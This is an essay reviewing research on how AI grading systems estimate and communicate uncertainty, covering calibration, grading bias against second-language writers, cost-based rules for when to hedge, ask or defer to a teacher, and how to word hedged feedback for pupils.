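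The University of Amsterdam course had 46 students and 130 questions and coding exercises. Four researchers marked the answers to provide reference scores. The team then simulated SURE, a procedure in which a person re-marks every answer whose most common score got less than 70% of the votes. Wrong scores often had unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, so with a single model many of them escaped review.

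Combining the votes of three different models worked better than using a single model, because the models did not all make the same mistakes. On the four assignments kept for testing, the combined system with human review scored about 93% of answers correctly, compared with 91% to 95% for human markers and 78% to 89% for the single models with human review. The combined system also sent more answers to people. It saved 26% to 58% of marking time, while one of the single models saved as much as 87%.

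Scores from a stronger model, GPT-5, hardly varied between gradings, whether or not they were right. Disagreement was rarer but no more informative, so human review changed few scores. With that review, 87% of GPT-5's course grades fell within the range of the human markers' grades, and using GPT-5 saved about 93% of the markers' time. Combining GPT-5 with two much weaker models raised the share of grades within the range to 96% but reduced the time saved to about 40%. The weaker models were poor graders, but their disagreement revealed some of the cases in which GPT-5 was consistently wrong.

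The same problem can arise before grading starts, when software reads a handwritten exam. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compared AI systems from successive studies on the same thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, using the work of the 252 students who agreed to take part. In the 2024 study, software turned the handwriting and diagrams into text, which GPT-4 then graded ten times. If the software misread a diagram, all ten gradings were based on the same misreading and could agree closely on a wrong score.

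Kortemeyer used R² to measure agreement between the AI's scores and the teaching assistants' scores. R² is the share of the variation in the AI's scores that is explained by a straight-line fit to the assistants' scores. In 2024, R² for the exam totals was 0.459. Keeping just the 84.1% of exams on which the ten gradings were most consistent raised it only to 0.491.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra read the scanned pages directly and graded each exam once. With no grades withheld, R² was 0.937. On a question that asked for a diagram, R² rose from 0.003 to 0.803. The marking guide and the rest of the procedure had also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the better model. Still, two years of progress reduced disagreement far more than the consistency check had.

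The 2026 system flagged parts of the exam for human review and, in place of a number, gave a reason such as illegible writing, two conflicting final answers or an unclear rule in the marking guide. Leaving out the flagged parts kept 62.8% of the grading decisions and raised R² to 0.980. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because students differed in how many parts remained. Both markers had more points to award on exams with more parts left, which makes their totals rise and fall together. Kortemeyer cautions that the model's criteria for flagging are opaque and that a flag is not a calibrated probability. Still, a learner can act more easily on a reason such as "two conflicting final answers" than on a score of 0.6.

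### How readily current models admit ignorance

Most of the models in these studies are small or no longer current, but the newest ones still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions, lets them decline to answer, and measures how often they guessed rather than declined on the questions they didn't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..."), compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, October 2026, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...").

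This test covers factual questions, not grading. A model that declines to name an obscure date may still give a firm verdict on a pupil's ambiguous sentence. A model that guesses at facts may also grade well, since GPT-6 Astra did well at grading the physics exam and a later version of it guessed on 59%. Still, the rates show that a designer can't assume a more capable new model will signal its doubt. A designer who switches models needs to measure calibration again on real student answers.

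### Whose answers draw low confidence

If a system is less sure about the answers of some groups of learners, those learners will see more hedges and get more follow-up questions, even when their work is just as good. Learners who write in a second language, use a dialect or phrase valid answers in unusual ways are the most likely to be affected. No published study seems to have measured grading confidence separately for any of these groups. Korthals and colleagues leave open whether their method flags some students' answers more than others, but they found that some students' answers were easier for the models to score correctly, which they say raises concerns about bias.

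Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a language model to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Within the same official proficiency band, writers with European first languages consistently got higher scores than writers with East Asian ones. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the style of answers but kept their content the same. Phrasing typical of non-native writers lowered essay scores by 0.90 to 1.35 points, even when the prompt included an instruction not to penalise style. Style made little difference in maths and programming. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that errors in scoring non-native writers' essays increased when the model correctly identified the writers as non-native,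 though the pattern varied between essay questions.

Biased scores aren't enough to tell how confident a system was. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which an AI gave multilingual pupils' science drawings mostly middling scores, while teachers used the whole scale. The middling scores might reflect doubt, but the comparison did not include confidence. It is just as plausible that a model would mark down non-native phrasing in all five gradings out of five. Second-language writers would then get fewer hedges than they should, and more false fails that look certain.

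A system can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups of learners. Suppose it gives 600 verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, 500 on answers by first-language writers and 100 on answers by second-language writers. If 420 verdicts in the first group and 60 in the second are right, the overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the stated confidence. But the verdicts are right 84% of the time for first-language writers and only 60% of the time for second-language writers.

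Unusual wording is a problem for any method that compares an answer with other people's. Cong and colleagues take an answer's ambiguity score from the nearest group of similar answers, even if nothing in that group closely resembles it. The pupil who wrote that metal "nicks the warmth out of ur hand quicker" would get a score based on answers that may mean something else. An intermediate version of the physics grader, published in 2025, looked for marks that did not fit the pattern of the whole class. Kortemeyer notes that an unusual but valid solution may not fit that pattern either. In earlier work on the Amsterdam course, Korthals and colleagues saw GPT-4o penalise correct but uncommon solutions.

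Small groups are at a further disadvantage. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), which is about machine learning in general, warns that systems that hold back when their confidence is low affect small subgroups differently from everyone else. A school or developer can check for this by comparing groups on average confidence, how often the system withholds a verdict, and the error rate of the verdicts learners see. A class with four second-language writers produces too few verdicts for this comparison, so the check has to combine answers from many classes.

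## Deciding whether to answer, hedge, ask or pass the case to a person

A calibrated confidence score shows how often a verdict will be wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much trouble it takes to avoid one. A designer who can quantify both, even roughly, can derive a simple rule for choosing between a verdict and a question.

### A rule from three costs

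Let *p* be the calibrated chance that the learner's answer is right. If the system marks the answer right, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that this is a false pass. If it marks the answer wrong, there is a chance of *p* that this is a false fail. A follow-up question costs the learner some time and effort in either case. The expected costs are

$$\text{mark right: } (1-p)\,C_{\text{pass}} \qquad \text{mark wrong: } p\,C_{\text{fail}} \qquad \text{ask: } C_{\text{ask}}$$

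where the three *C*s are the costs of a false pass, a false fail and a question. The system should take whichever action has the lowest expected cost. It marks the answer right when (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false pass is below the cost of asking, marks it wrong when *p* times the cost of a false fail is below the cost of asking, and otherwise asks.

Suppose that in a practice exercise the loss is 3 for a false pass, 1 for a false fail and 0.3 for a question. The loss could be measured in any unit, such as minutes of lost learning, because only the ratios matter. The numbers are illustrative, though a higher loss for false passes fits the evidence that they do more damage to understanding. With these numbers, the system should mark answers right when *p* is above 0.9, mark them wrong when it is below 0.3, and ask a question in between. The spoon answer has a 0.6 chance of being right,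 so the expected loss is 1.2 for marking it correct, 0.6 for marking it incorrect and 0.3 for asking a question.

The value *p* is the chance that the learner's answer is right, while confidence is the chance that the system's verdict is right. An "incorrect" verdict with a confidence of 0.8 therefore means that *p* is 0.2. This system needs a confidence of 0.9 to display "correct" but only 0.7 to display "incorrect". A single cut-off of 0.8 for both verdicts would display some "correct" verdicts that are too doubtful and withhold some "incorrect" verdicts that are safe enough to show.

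Changing one cost at a time moves the thresholds:

| Change | False pass | False fail | Question | Mark right above | Mark wrong below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Question costs more | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Question costs less | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| False pass costs less | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| False fail costs more | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

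A learner who has already answered four follow-up questions may find the fifth twice as tiresome, as in the second row. If the penalty for asking a question reaches 0.75, the two thresholds meet and the system should never ask.

A fixed penalty for asking also assumes that the reply resolves the uncertainty. Suppose instead that asking carries a penalty of 0.1 for the time it takes, and that the system still misjudges one answer in ten after reading the reply. With the original penalties for mistakes, it should then ask when *p* is between about 0.33 and 0.93, nearly the same range as before. If it misjudges three in ten, the range shrinks to about 0.63 to 0.83. Asking is therefore much less useful when the system interprets replies poorly.

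### Earlier work on declining to decide

Machine-learning researchers call this a "reject option". In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace its study back to 1970, when Chow published a paper with the equal-cost version of the rule above. In the two-category form given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), every mistake costs 1 and declining costs *c*. The classifier decides only if the probability of one category is above 1 − *c* or below *c*. If *c* is 0.2, that probability must be above 0.8 or below 0.2.

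Doctors have a similar rule for decisions where one mistake does more harm than the other. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and tests only between the two. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

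*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice, and that the costs such rules rely on are usually unknown. One alternative it describes is to cap the share of cases the classifier may decline and minimise the cost of mistakes within that limit.

A cap suits a teacher who has time to check 20 answers a night. The teacher should get the 20 answers with the highest expected loss under the better of the two automatic verdicts, and these are not always the least certain ones. If accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 3 and rejecting a right one as a loss of 1, an answer with a *p* of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.5 when the system marks it wrong, which is the better verdict. An answer with a *p* of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.75 under either verdict,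 so it should go to the teacher first.

Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish rejecting a case because it is ambiguous, meaning it could belong to more than one category, from rejecting it because it is novel, meaning it is unlike the training data. The cost rule uses only *p*, so it gives both cases the same response, although the system should ask the learner a question only when the case is ambiguous.

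### When a hedge is enough

A hedge takes less effort from the learner than a question, because the learner reads one more sentence and doesn't have to write a reply. It prevents harm only if the learner then finds the mistake. Suppose a doubtful pass has a *p* of 0.8, and reading the hedge and checking the point adds a loss of 0.05. The expected loss is 0.6 for a plain "correct" and 0.3 for a question. If 70% of learners with a false pass would find their mistake after a hedge, the hedge has an expected loss of 0.23, the lowest of the three. If only 20% would, its expected loss is 0.53, and the system should ask. The hedge is better than the question when more than about 58% would find their mistake.

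A hedge is the better choice when the learner can check the point without help. A programming student who reads "The automatic check is not sure that your function handles an empty list" can run the function on an empty list. A pupil who believes that metal is naturally colder than other materials has no such test, and checking an answer against that belief will only make the answer seem right.

Probably well below 58% of learners can find a conceptual mistake alone. On the Illinois exam, students' appeals did not identify the answers that the grader had wrongly failed. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a report on a course that replaced lectures with weekly tests, 7 of 18 students said they could only sometimes or rarely tell when an AI explanation was wrong.

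Showing a model answer next to the hedge may help. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), which compares human and AI tutors for computer science students, describes one false pass. A student wrote that some code copied a list and disposed of the "non-string variables", when it disposed of the strings. The AI tutor accepted this, and the student noticed the mistake only after seeing model answers. This is a single case, however, and most students in the Illinois practice study missed their false passes despite seeing model answers.

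### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

A false pass is especially hard to avoid when the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Suppose a pupil works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the question contains negatives. This gives −3, which is correct. The same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. A system that checks only the answer to the first question would confirm the faulty method.

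Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, tested how well language models detect such cases. They used 20,964 responses to 15 questions on Eedi, an online maths platform. Each response consists of a multiple-choice answer and an explanation averaging 16 words. Human raters had judged about 60% of the responses to be right with sound reasoning, 38% to be wrong, and 1.6% to be right with faulty reasoning.

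Exam markers often give one mark for the answer and another for the method. Imran and Bulathwela built on this distinction to create four categories, each with its own route:

| Category | Next step |
|---|---|
| Right answer, clear and valid reasoning | Confirm the answer |
| Right answer, explanation too brief to judge | Ask a follow-up question |
| Right answer, visibly faulty reasoning | Check further, then pass the case to a teacher |
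| Wrong answer | Respond using the answer key |

The second category exists because a model limited to "misconception" and "no misconception" would have to guess about brief explanations. It would either attribute misconceptions to students who had merely written little or pass them without further review.

The test set of 3,702 responses contained 61 right answers with faulty reasoning and 2,221 with sound reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela compared BERT, a small, older language model that they trained on Eedi responses, with two larger models that they gave instructions and a marking guide. BERT could choose only between "misconception" and "no misconception" for right answers. These counts follow from the published percentages:

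| Model | Faulty reasoning detected (of 61) | Faulty reasoning judged too brief | Sound reasoning flagged as faulty (of 2,221) | False alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 | not applicable | 16 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 11 | 198 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 | 7 | 400 | 7.8 |

Gemma, which can run on an ordinary computer, detected 83.6% of the faulty reasoning but also flagged 18.0% of the sound reasoning. Because there were 36 sound explanations for every faulty one, it raised about eight false alarms for each real case it caught. At the same detection rate, Gemma would have to flag only 2.3% of the sound explanations for false alarms to equal the real cases it caught. The marking guide had already cut the false-alarm rate from 25.4% to 18.0% without changing detection.

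Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a yes-or-no detector can't work alone "at any foreseeable accuracy", but their results for BERT suggest a more limited conclusion. BERT missed 26 of the 61 faulty explanations, a serious weakness in a tutor that works without a teacher. But 35 of its 51 flags were correct, compared with 51 of Gemma's 451, so a busy teacher might prefer BERT.

Better questions would prevent many of these cases. In a companion paper, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela report that 71% of the 343 cases in the full data came from two questions. One was the subtraction above, and the other asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15. In both, a common mistake happens to give the right answer with the numbers chosen. Question writers can check for this in advance and change the numbers, which is much easier than detecting the faulty reasoning afterwards.

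### Are unnecessary questions harmless?

Imran and Bulathwela propose using their system either on a teacher's dashboard, where it would select cases for the teacher to review, or in an automatic tutor, where every flag would trigger a follow-up question to the student. They call false alarms in the tutor "pedagogically benign" because explaining one's reasoning is good practice whether or not there is a misconception. In terms of the cost rule, they assume that asking a question has almost no downside.

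The number of unnecessary questions is a reason to doubt this. Gemma passed only 62.4% of the sound explanations outright. If the tutor questioned every student whose right answer was not passed outright, it would ask about 835 students with sound reasoning to explain themselves again in order to reach 58 with faulty reasoning, or about 14 unnecessary questions for each useful one.

With illustrative penalties of 3 for a false pass and 0.3 for a question, whether the tutor should ask depends on how Gemma classified the explanation. Of the explanations Gemma flagged as faulty, 11% really were. Passing them all would carry an expected penalty of 0.34 each, so a question is just worthwhile. The explanations Gemma labelled too brief included 7 faulty ones and about 435 sound ones, assuming all the remaining sound explanations fell into this group. Passing these would carry an expected penalty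 of only about 0.05 each, so the tutor should confirm the answer and move on.

Faulty reasoning was rarer among the "too brief" explanations (1 in 63) than among right answers in general (1 in 37). The true rate may be higher, since human raters can't see a misconception in a very brief explanation either. For most of the faulty explanations in this group, the raters could not name a specific misconception.

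Students may also dislike being questioned about an answer they think is good enough. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, five participants complained about tutors who wouldn't accept their wording, and one called this "nitpicky". One student had understood the code and felt the human tutor just wanted a more elegant answer. Participants complained about both human and AI tutors, so the request itself seems to cause the irritation.

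A question could also make students doubt sound reasoning, as false fails seemed to do in the Illinois practice study. A question is milder than a false fail, but a student who has just written an explanation may take a request for another as a sign that the first was wrong. But false fails did no clear harm to the study's interviewees, who had to explain their thinking after every mark.

Imran and Bulathwela have no direct evidence on this point. They generated follow-up questions for seven of the faulty explanations, but no student had answered any of them. Researchers could test the claim by randomly giving students with sound explanations either a confirmation or a question, then comparing their later answers and how many finish the exercise. The result may depend on the question. A student who understands negative numbers can solve (−5) − (−8) in a few seconds, and has less reason to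 feel accused than one who is told "Please explain your reasoning again."

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

If a grade depends on the verdict, a person should decide the doubtful cases. The student may no longer be available to answer a question, and someone has to be able to justify the result. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study of secondary school classrooms, found that many students questioned AI scores, especially when a low grade came with positive comments. Teachers often stepped in to explain the feedback and made the final decision on grades.

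The cost rule works for human review too, with the marker's time in place of the learner's. Suppose that on an exam a false fail is weighted at 3, a false pass at 1 and a review at 0.3. The system should then pass answers by itself when *p* is above 0.7, fail them by itself when *p* is below 0.1, and send the rest to a marker. After the Illinois exam, Azad and colleagues went further and had two members of the research team independently mark all 1,140 responses, including those the grader had passed. Students whom the grader had wrongly denied credit then received it.

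Researchers usually set the threshold to reach a target accuracy, without weighing how serious each kind of mistake is. Cong and colleagues describe an earlier system whose designers used marked answers to find a threshold that kept errors in automatic marking within a limit. Raikote and colleagues also used marked answers to set the threshold for CHiL(L)Grader. On the data-mining answers, its agreement with human markers was 0.882 on the answers it marked itself and 0.535 on those it passed to people, so it did pass on the harder cases. But Raikote and colleagues simulated the human review by filling in the existing marks, so the experiment didn't account for teachers getting tired, making mistakes or disagreeing with the marking guide.

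A system can also learn which answers to pass on. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning When to Defer to Humans for Short Answer Grading*, worked with answers from a middle-school physics unit about roller coasters. Their grader sorted each answer as incorrect, partly correct or correct. They then trained a second, simple model to predict when the grader would be wrong, based on its probabilities, its verdict and its past accuracy on the question. One setting controls how readily this model passes answers to a person. The results on 467 test answers were as follows:

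| Policy | Passed to a person | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on answers the grader kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader decides everything | 0% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Fixed probability threshold | 27.1% | 76.3% | 68% |
| Learned policy, standard setting | 24.2% | 78.0% | 71% |
| Learned policy, cautious setting | 65.0% | 92.9% | 80% |

The last column follows from the other two because Li, Zhang and colleagues counted every answer passed to a person as correctly marked. They describe the cautious setting as matching human accuracy, which was 93% in this project, but a fifth of the marks the grader would give students were still wrong. If the human markers were 93% accurate on the answers passed to them, overall accuracy would fall to about 88%. Overall accuracy can therefore look high mainly because people did most of the marking.

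The learned policy also gives all mistakes equal weight, and it was least likely to send a person an answer that the grader had marked correct. This makes sense for accuracy, since those verdicts were the most reliable. In practice work, marking a wrong answer correct may do more harm, so a designer could give that mistake extra weight in training. The policy would then send more doubtful "correct" verdicts to a person.

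The Illinois exam, held in 2019, used retries and appeals in place of a confidence threshold, and both had drawbacks. Of the students wrongly failed on their first attempt, 73% got credit on the second and the rest on the third, though a few of them did so with a wrong answer. Because the same fallible grader marked every attempt, retries also helped students who never submitted a right answer. If each wrong answer has a separate 12% chance of passing, three attempts give a 32% chance of at least one pass, which is close to the 32.9% that Azad and colleagues observed.

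Azad and colleagues later favoured two attempts, with a penalty of 10% to 30% on the second, and considered a single attempt with a more lenient grader. They also judged it unfair to use appeals to find grading mistakes, because appeals reward students who complain. With a confidence threshold, a person also sees doubtful answers from students who don't complain.

### Do people correct the AI's marks?

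Human review only helps if the reviewer notices the mistake. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review in an economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The system, FeedbackWriter, judged whether an essay met each criterion in the marking guide and drafted a comment. The assistants could accept, change or ignore its suggestions, and students saw only what the assistants approved. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants and their classes to work with or without the AI suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second.

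The assistants overruled 11.3% of the AI's judgements. Students whose assistants had the AI suggestions wrote revisions that scored about half a standard deviation higher, meeting roughly two more criteria. They did no better on a later test of the material, and the assistants saved no time. The revision scores came from the same AI marking process that had produced the suggestions, so students may have been learning to satisfy that process in particular.

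It is hard to say how many AI mistakes the assistants missed. An expert checked 2,100 judgements from the same marking process and found that 15.4% were wrong. If the judgements that the assistants saw were about as accurate, the assistants missed at least some mistakes. Clearer criteria seemed to help more than careful checking. The assistants changed more than four judgements per essay on the first assignment but fewer than one on the second, which had more straightforward criteria.

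Several assistants preferred the AI to be too strict rather than too lenient, because they found it easier to check a problem it had flagged than to find one it had missed. That is reasonable for comments on a draft. It is risky for grades if reviewers tend to accept harsh marks, and *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found evidence that they do.

In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the work's five parts were correct. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and for others the fair mark was 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient. The researchers also told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system.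 The teachers then gave their own mark.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, their distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues say that teachers corrected lenient mistakes equally well under both labels, but their marks were 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, further off than for harsh suggestions.

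The teachers accepted the AI's harsh mistakes even though they rated it lower than a human colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made them more vigilant. Real marking could give worse results, because the checklist in the experiment made the fair mark easy to work out, but teachers may also take more care when a real student is affected. The experiment also differs from deferral in that nobody told the teachers the AI was unsure. Teachers who know that the system passed them a case because it was unsure might be less inclined to accept its mark.

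It may be safer not to show the AI's mark at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on wildlife photographs in which people and software together were most accurate when the people were told only that the software had declined to decide. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, whereas the Greek teachers gave harsh AI marks too much. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such errors in weighting can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case entirely to the human or entirely to the AI.

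If a school does show markers the AI's verdict, overruling it should take little effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people who check AI-generated labels, found that they let more errors stand when they had to supply a correction for each label they rejected. In FeedbackWriter, one click reversed a judgement. The assistants said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's verdict. A system could enforce this by hiding its verdict until the marker has entered their own.

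Even a person who marks independently may be wrong. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) examined pairs of people who marked the same computer science exam. The two markers differed by an average of 0.85 points in the closest pair and 3.55 in the furthest apart, and a student's expected score depended partly on which pair marked the work. Passing a case to a person therefore risks another error, as well as taking time. If the marking guide is unclear, a second marker may only add another opinion, and the school would do better to rewrite the guide.

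## Wording and displaying the uncertainty

Most of the sample hedged messages below are for the pupil who wrote that the metal spoon feels colder "because the metal lets the heat out faster". Suppose the system marks this answer right with a calibrated confidence of 0.8, which means that about one in five answers it marks right at that confidence is wrong. The samples are illustrations that nobody has tested on pupils.

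### Words, numbers and symbols

A hedge can be a phrase, a number or a symbol.

- Weaker: "Correct (0.8)."
- Better: "Probably correct. About 8 in 10 answers marked this way are right."

A pupil could easily mistake 0.8 for a mark and think the answer earned four fifths of the credit. The second message explains what the number counts. The number should be round, because a grading model's confidence can be off by 0.1 or more, and "83%" would suggest more precision than the system has.

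A symbol such as an amber dot is quick to read and fits beside each point in an essay. The essay checker PyrEval, for example, displayed its confidence in a chart. But colours and bars often show how well a pupil did, so an amber dot beside a right answer can look like half marks. The dot needs a short phrase next to it, at least until pupils have learned what it means.

Hedged wording needs no key to explain it, but people disagree about what it means. The most detailed evidence comes from outside education. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had 25 people in the United States play a trivia game about little-known national capitals with an AI character called Marvin. Players saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply and chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later, so they had little except the phrase to base their choice on.

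| Opening words | Players who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It could be" | 8% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Six players relied on "probable" and 17 on "likely", although the two words have almost the same dictionary meaning. The awkward wording of "It is probable it's" may have put some people off. Smaller differences mean little, because each player accounts for 4 percentage points. "Very likely" scored below "likely", and "I'm not confident, maybe it's" scored at least 12 points above "I am not confident, maybe it's".

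These figures aren't the probabilities that people attach to the phrases. Deciding whether to rely on "it is likely" can be thought of as two steps, in which the reader turns the phrase into a rough chance, say 70%, and then compares that with the chance they want before acting. Two readers who both take "likely" to mean 70% will act differently if one wants 60% and the other wants 90%. Other readers will take "likely" to mean something other than 70%. Players mostly agreed about the phrases at either end of the table and split over those in the middle, which a designer would use to express a confidence of 0.8.

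*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same team, cites research from the 1980s onwards which found that each person interprets such phrases consistently but that interpretations vary widely between people. The team also ran three experiments, each with 50 people, to test whether the setting changes how people respond to a phrase. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when the system usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation. Opening with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" also raised reliance, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average.

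A pupil who is used to seeing "Definitely correct!" may take "probably correct" as a bad sign. The same hedge may also have less effect in a maths exercise than in a history one.

### A fixed table of phrases

Since each reader is fairly consistent, a system that always uses the same phrase for the same level of confidence gives learners a chance to find out what it means. A simple table for passes might look like this:

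| Calibrated confidence in the pass | What the pupil sees |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | "Correct." |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | "Probably correct", with the point to check |
| Below 0.7 | A follow-up question and no verdict |

Fails need their own table, because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm.

With a fixed table, the designer can also check the wording against results. If teachers re-mark 200 answers that got "probably correct" and find that only 120 were right, the phrase is too strong or the band is too wide. This check is much harder when a language model picks its own words. It might express the same 0.8 confidence as "likely" to one pupil and "I think" to another, and 68% of Marvin's players relied on the first phrase but only 44% on the second. Ordinary code can choose the phrase from the confidence score while the language model writes the rest of the feedback.

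People can learn such a scheme quickly under good conditions. In a second version of the Marvin game, 25 new players saw the whole answer, made their choice and then found out whether it was right, for 50 rounds. Marvin's answers were always right when worded confidently and always wrong when worded doubtfully. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones. Pupils face a harder task, because "probably correct" is right four times in five and a pupil whose wrong answer was passed may never find out.

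Early overconfidence also seemed to do more lasting harm in the game than early underconfidence. For another group, Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. These players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again. They also began to rely on some of the answers Marvin sounded unsure of, although those were always wrong. For a third group, Marvin sounded unsure of five right answers. They did worse at first, at 66%, but reached 98% later. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to screen out careless ones, so the scores are probably too high. Even so, the comparison supports having a new feedback system start cautiously and drop hedges as evidence of its accuracy builds up.

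Leaving out a hedge can signal confidence. In the first version of the game, players relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." 86% of the time, compared with 89% for confident phrases. Pupils will probably read a bare "Correct" as certain too, so a system should use it only when it is sure of its verdict.

### Whose doubt it is

- Weaker: "It is unclear whether this is correct."
- Better: "The automatic check is not sure whether this is correct."

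"It is unclear" leaves out who is unsure and why, and a pupil may conclude that the writing is at fault. "I am not sure" attributes the doubt to the system but makes the software sound like a person. Naming the automatic check as the source of the doubt avoids both problems.

Marvin's players responded almost the same way to first-person and impersonal hedges. Of the 25, one relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and two relied on "It is not clear, maybe it's". However, *REL-A.I* cites an experiment with medical questions in which people relied less on answers hedged with "I" than on impersonal ones. Both experiments used factual questions, so the uncertainty could not be blamed on anything the reader had written. The choice of hedge may matter more when the message is about the reader's own work.

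The message should also match the reason for the doubt, if the system can identify it. The spoon answer is ambiguous because the heat could be leaving the hand or the spoon. Another pupil's answer, that metal "nicks the warmth out of ur hand quicker", is clear to any teacher, but its wording is unusual for the classifier.

- Weaker, for the second pupil: "Your answer is not clear enough to mark."
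- Better: "The automatic check has trouble with this wording. Your answer may well be right."

The weaker message would suit the first pupil better, but it still leaves out what is unclear. A more useful message would be "'Lets the heat out' could mean out of your hand or out of the spoon."

When the cause of the uncertainty is unknown, it is safer to attribute it to the system than to the pupil's writing. Feedback that calls a sentence unclear may lead a pupil to rewrite a clear one for no reason. If the sentence is in fact ambiguous, the pupil loses little by reading that the system may have misread it. Second-language writers could be wrongly criticized especially often if their phrasing lowers the classifier's confidence.

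### Pointing to the doubtful part

Many AI products carry a permanent notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is the same whether the system's confidence in a verdict is 0.6 or 0.99, so it can't help a learner decide which verdicts to check. The Tokyo maths tutor's warning about its cartoon fox was one such notice.

- Weaker: "AI can make mistakes. Please check your work."
- Better: "The automatic check could not tell where you think the heat comes from."

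The system must identify which point caused the doubt before it can write the second message. Judging each point in the marking guide separately is sounder than asking a language model to explain its low confidence, because the model may produce a believable reason that had nothing to do with the score. If the system has a confidence of 0.97 that the pupil mentioned fast conduction and 0.55 that the pupil said heat leaves the hand, the message should be about the second point. It should name the point without giving the answer, because a message like "Check that you said the heat comes from your hand" would let a pupil with the wrong idea copy the right one.

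The position of the hedge matters too.

- Weaker: "Correct! Metal carries heat away faster than wood does. Please note that this result is not certain."
- Better: "Probably correct, but check one point."

In the Illinois practice study, students often skimmed or skipped the feedback once they had seen a pass, so many would have missed a hedge at the end. They paid attention for longer after a fail, so the order matters less there. The Marvin game can't show which order works better because its phrases always came first.

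Finally, the learner needs something to do about the doubt.

- Weaker: "Probably correct, but the automatic check is not sure."
- Better: "Probably correct, but the automatic check could not tell where you think the heat comes from. Reread your sentence. If it already says so, keep it. If not, add it."

The words "keep it" are for the four pupils in five whose answer is right, some of whom may otherwise assume that any request to check means they should change something. For a doubtful fail, the equivalent message might be: "Probably incorrect. The automatic check did not find where the heat comes from. If you said this in other words, keep your answer and ask your teacher to look at it."

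### Hedges that sound like a polite "wrong"

People also hedge when they have no doubt. Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2022), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, trained software to recognise hedges in conversations between teenage tutors and their partners. In one of their examples, "that's kind of a wrong answer", the speaker knows the answer is wrong and says "kind of" to reduce the listener's embarrassment. Speakers also hedge to protect themselves, as when a student says "I think I might have to add 6" in case the step is wrong.

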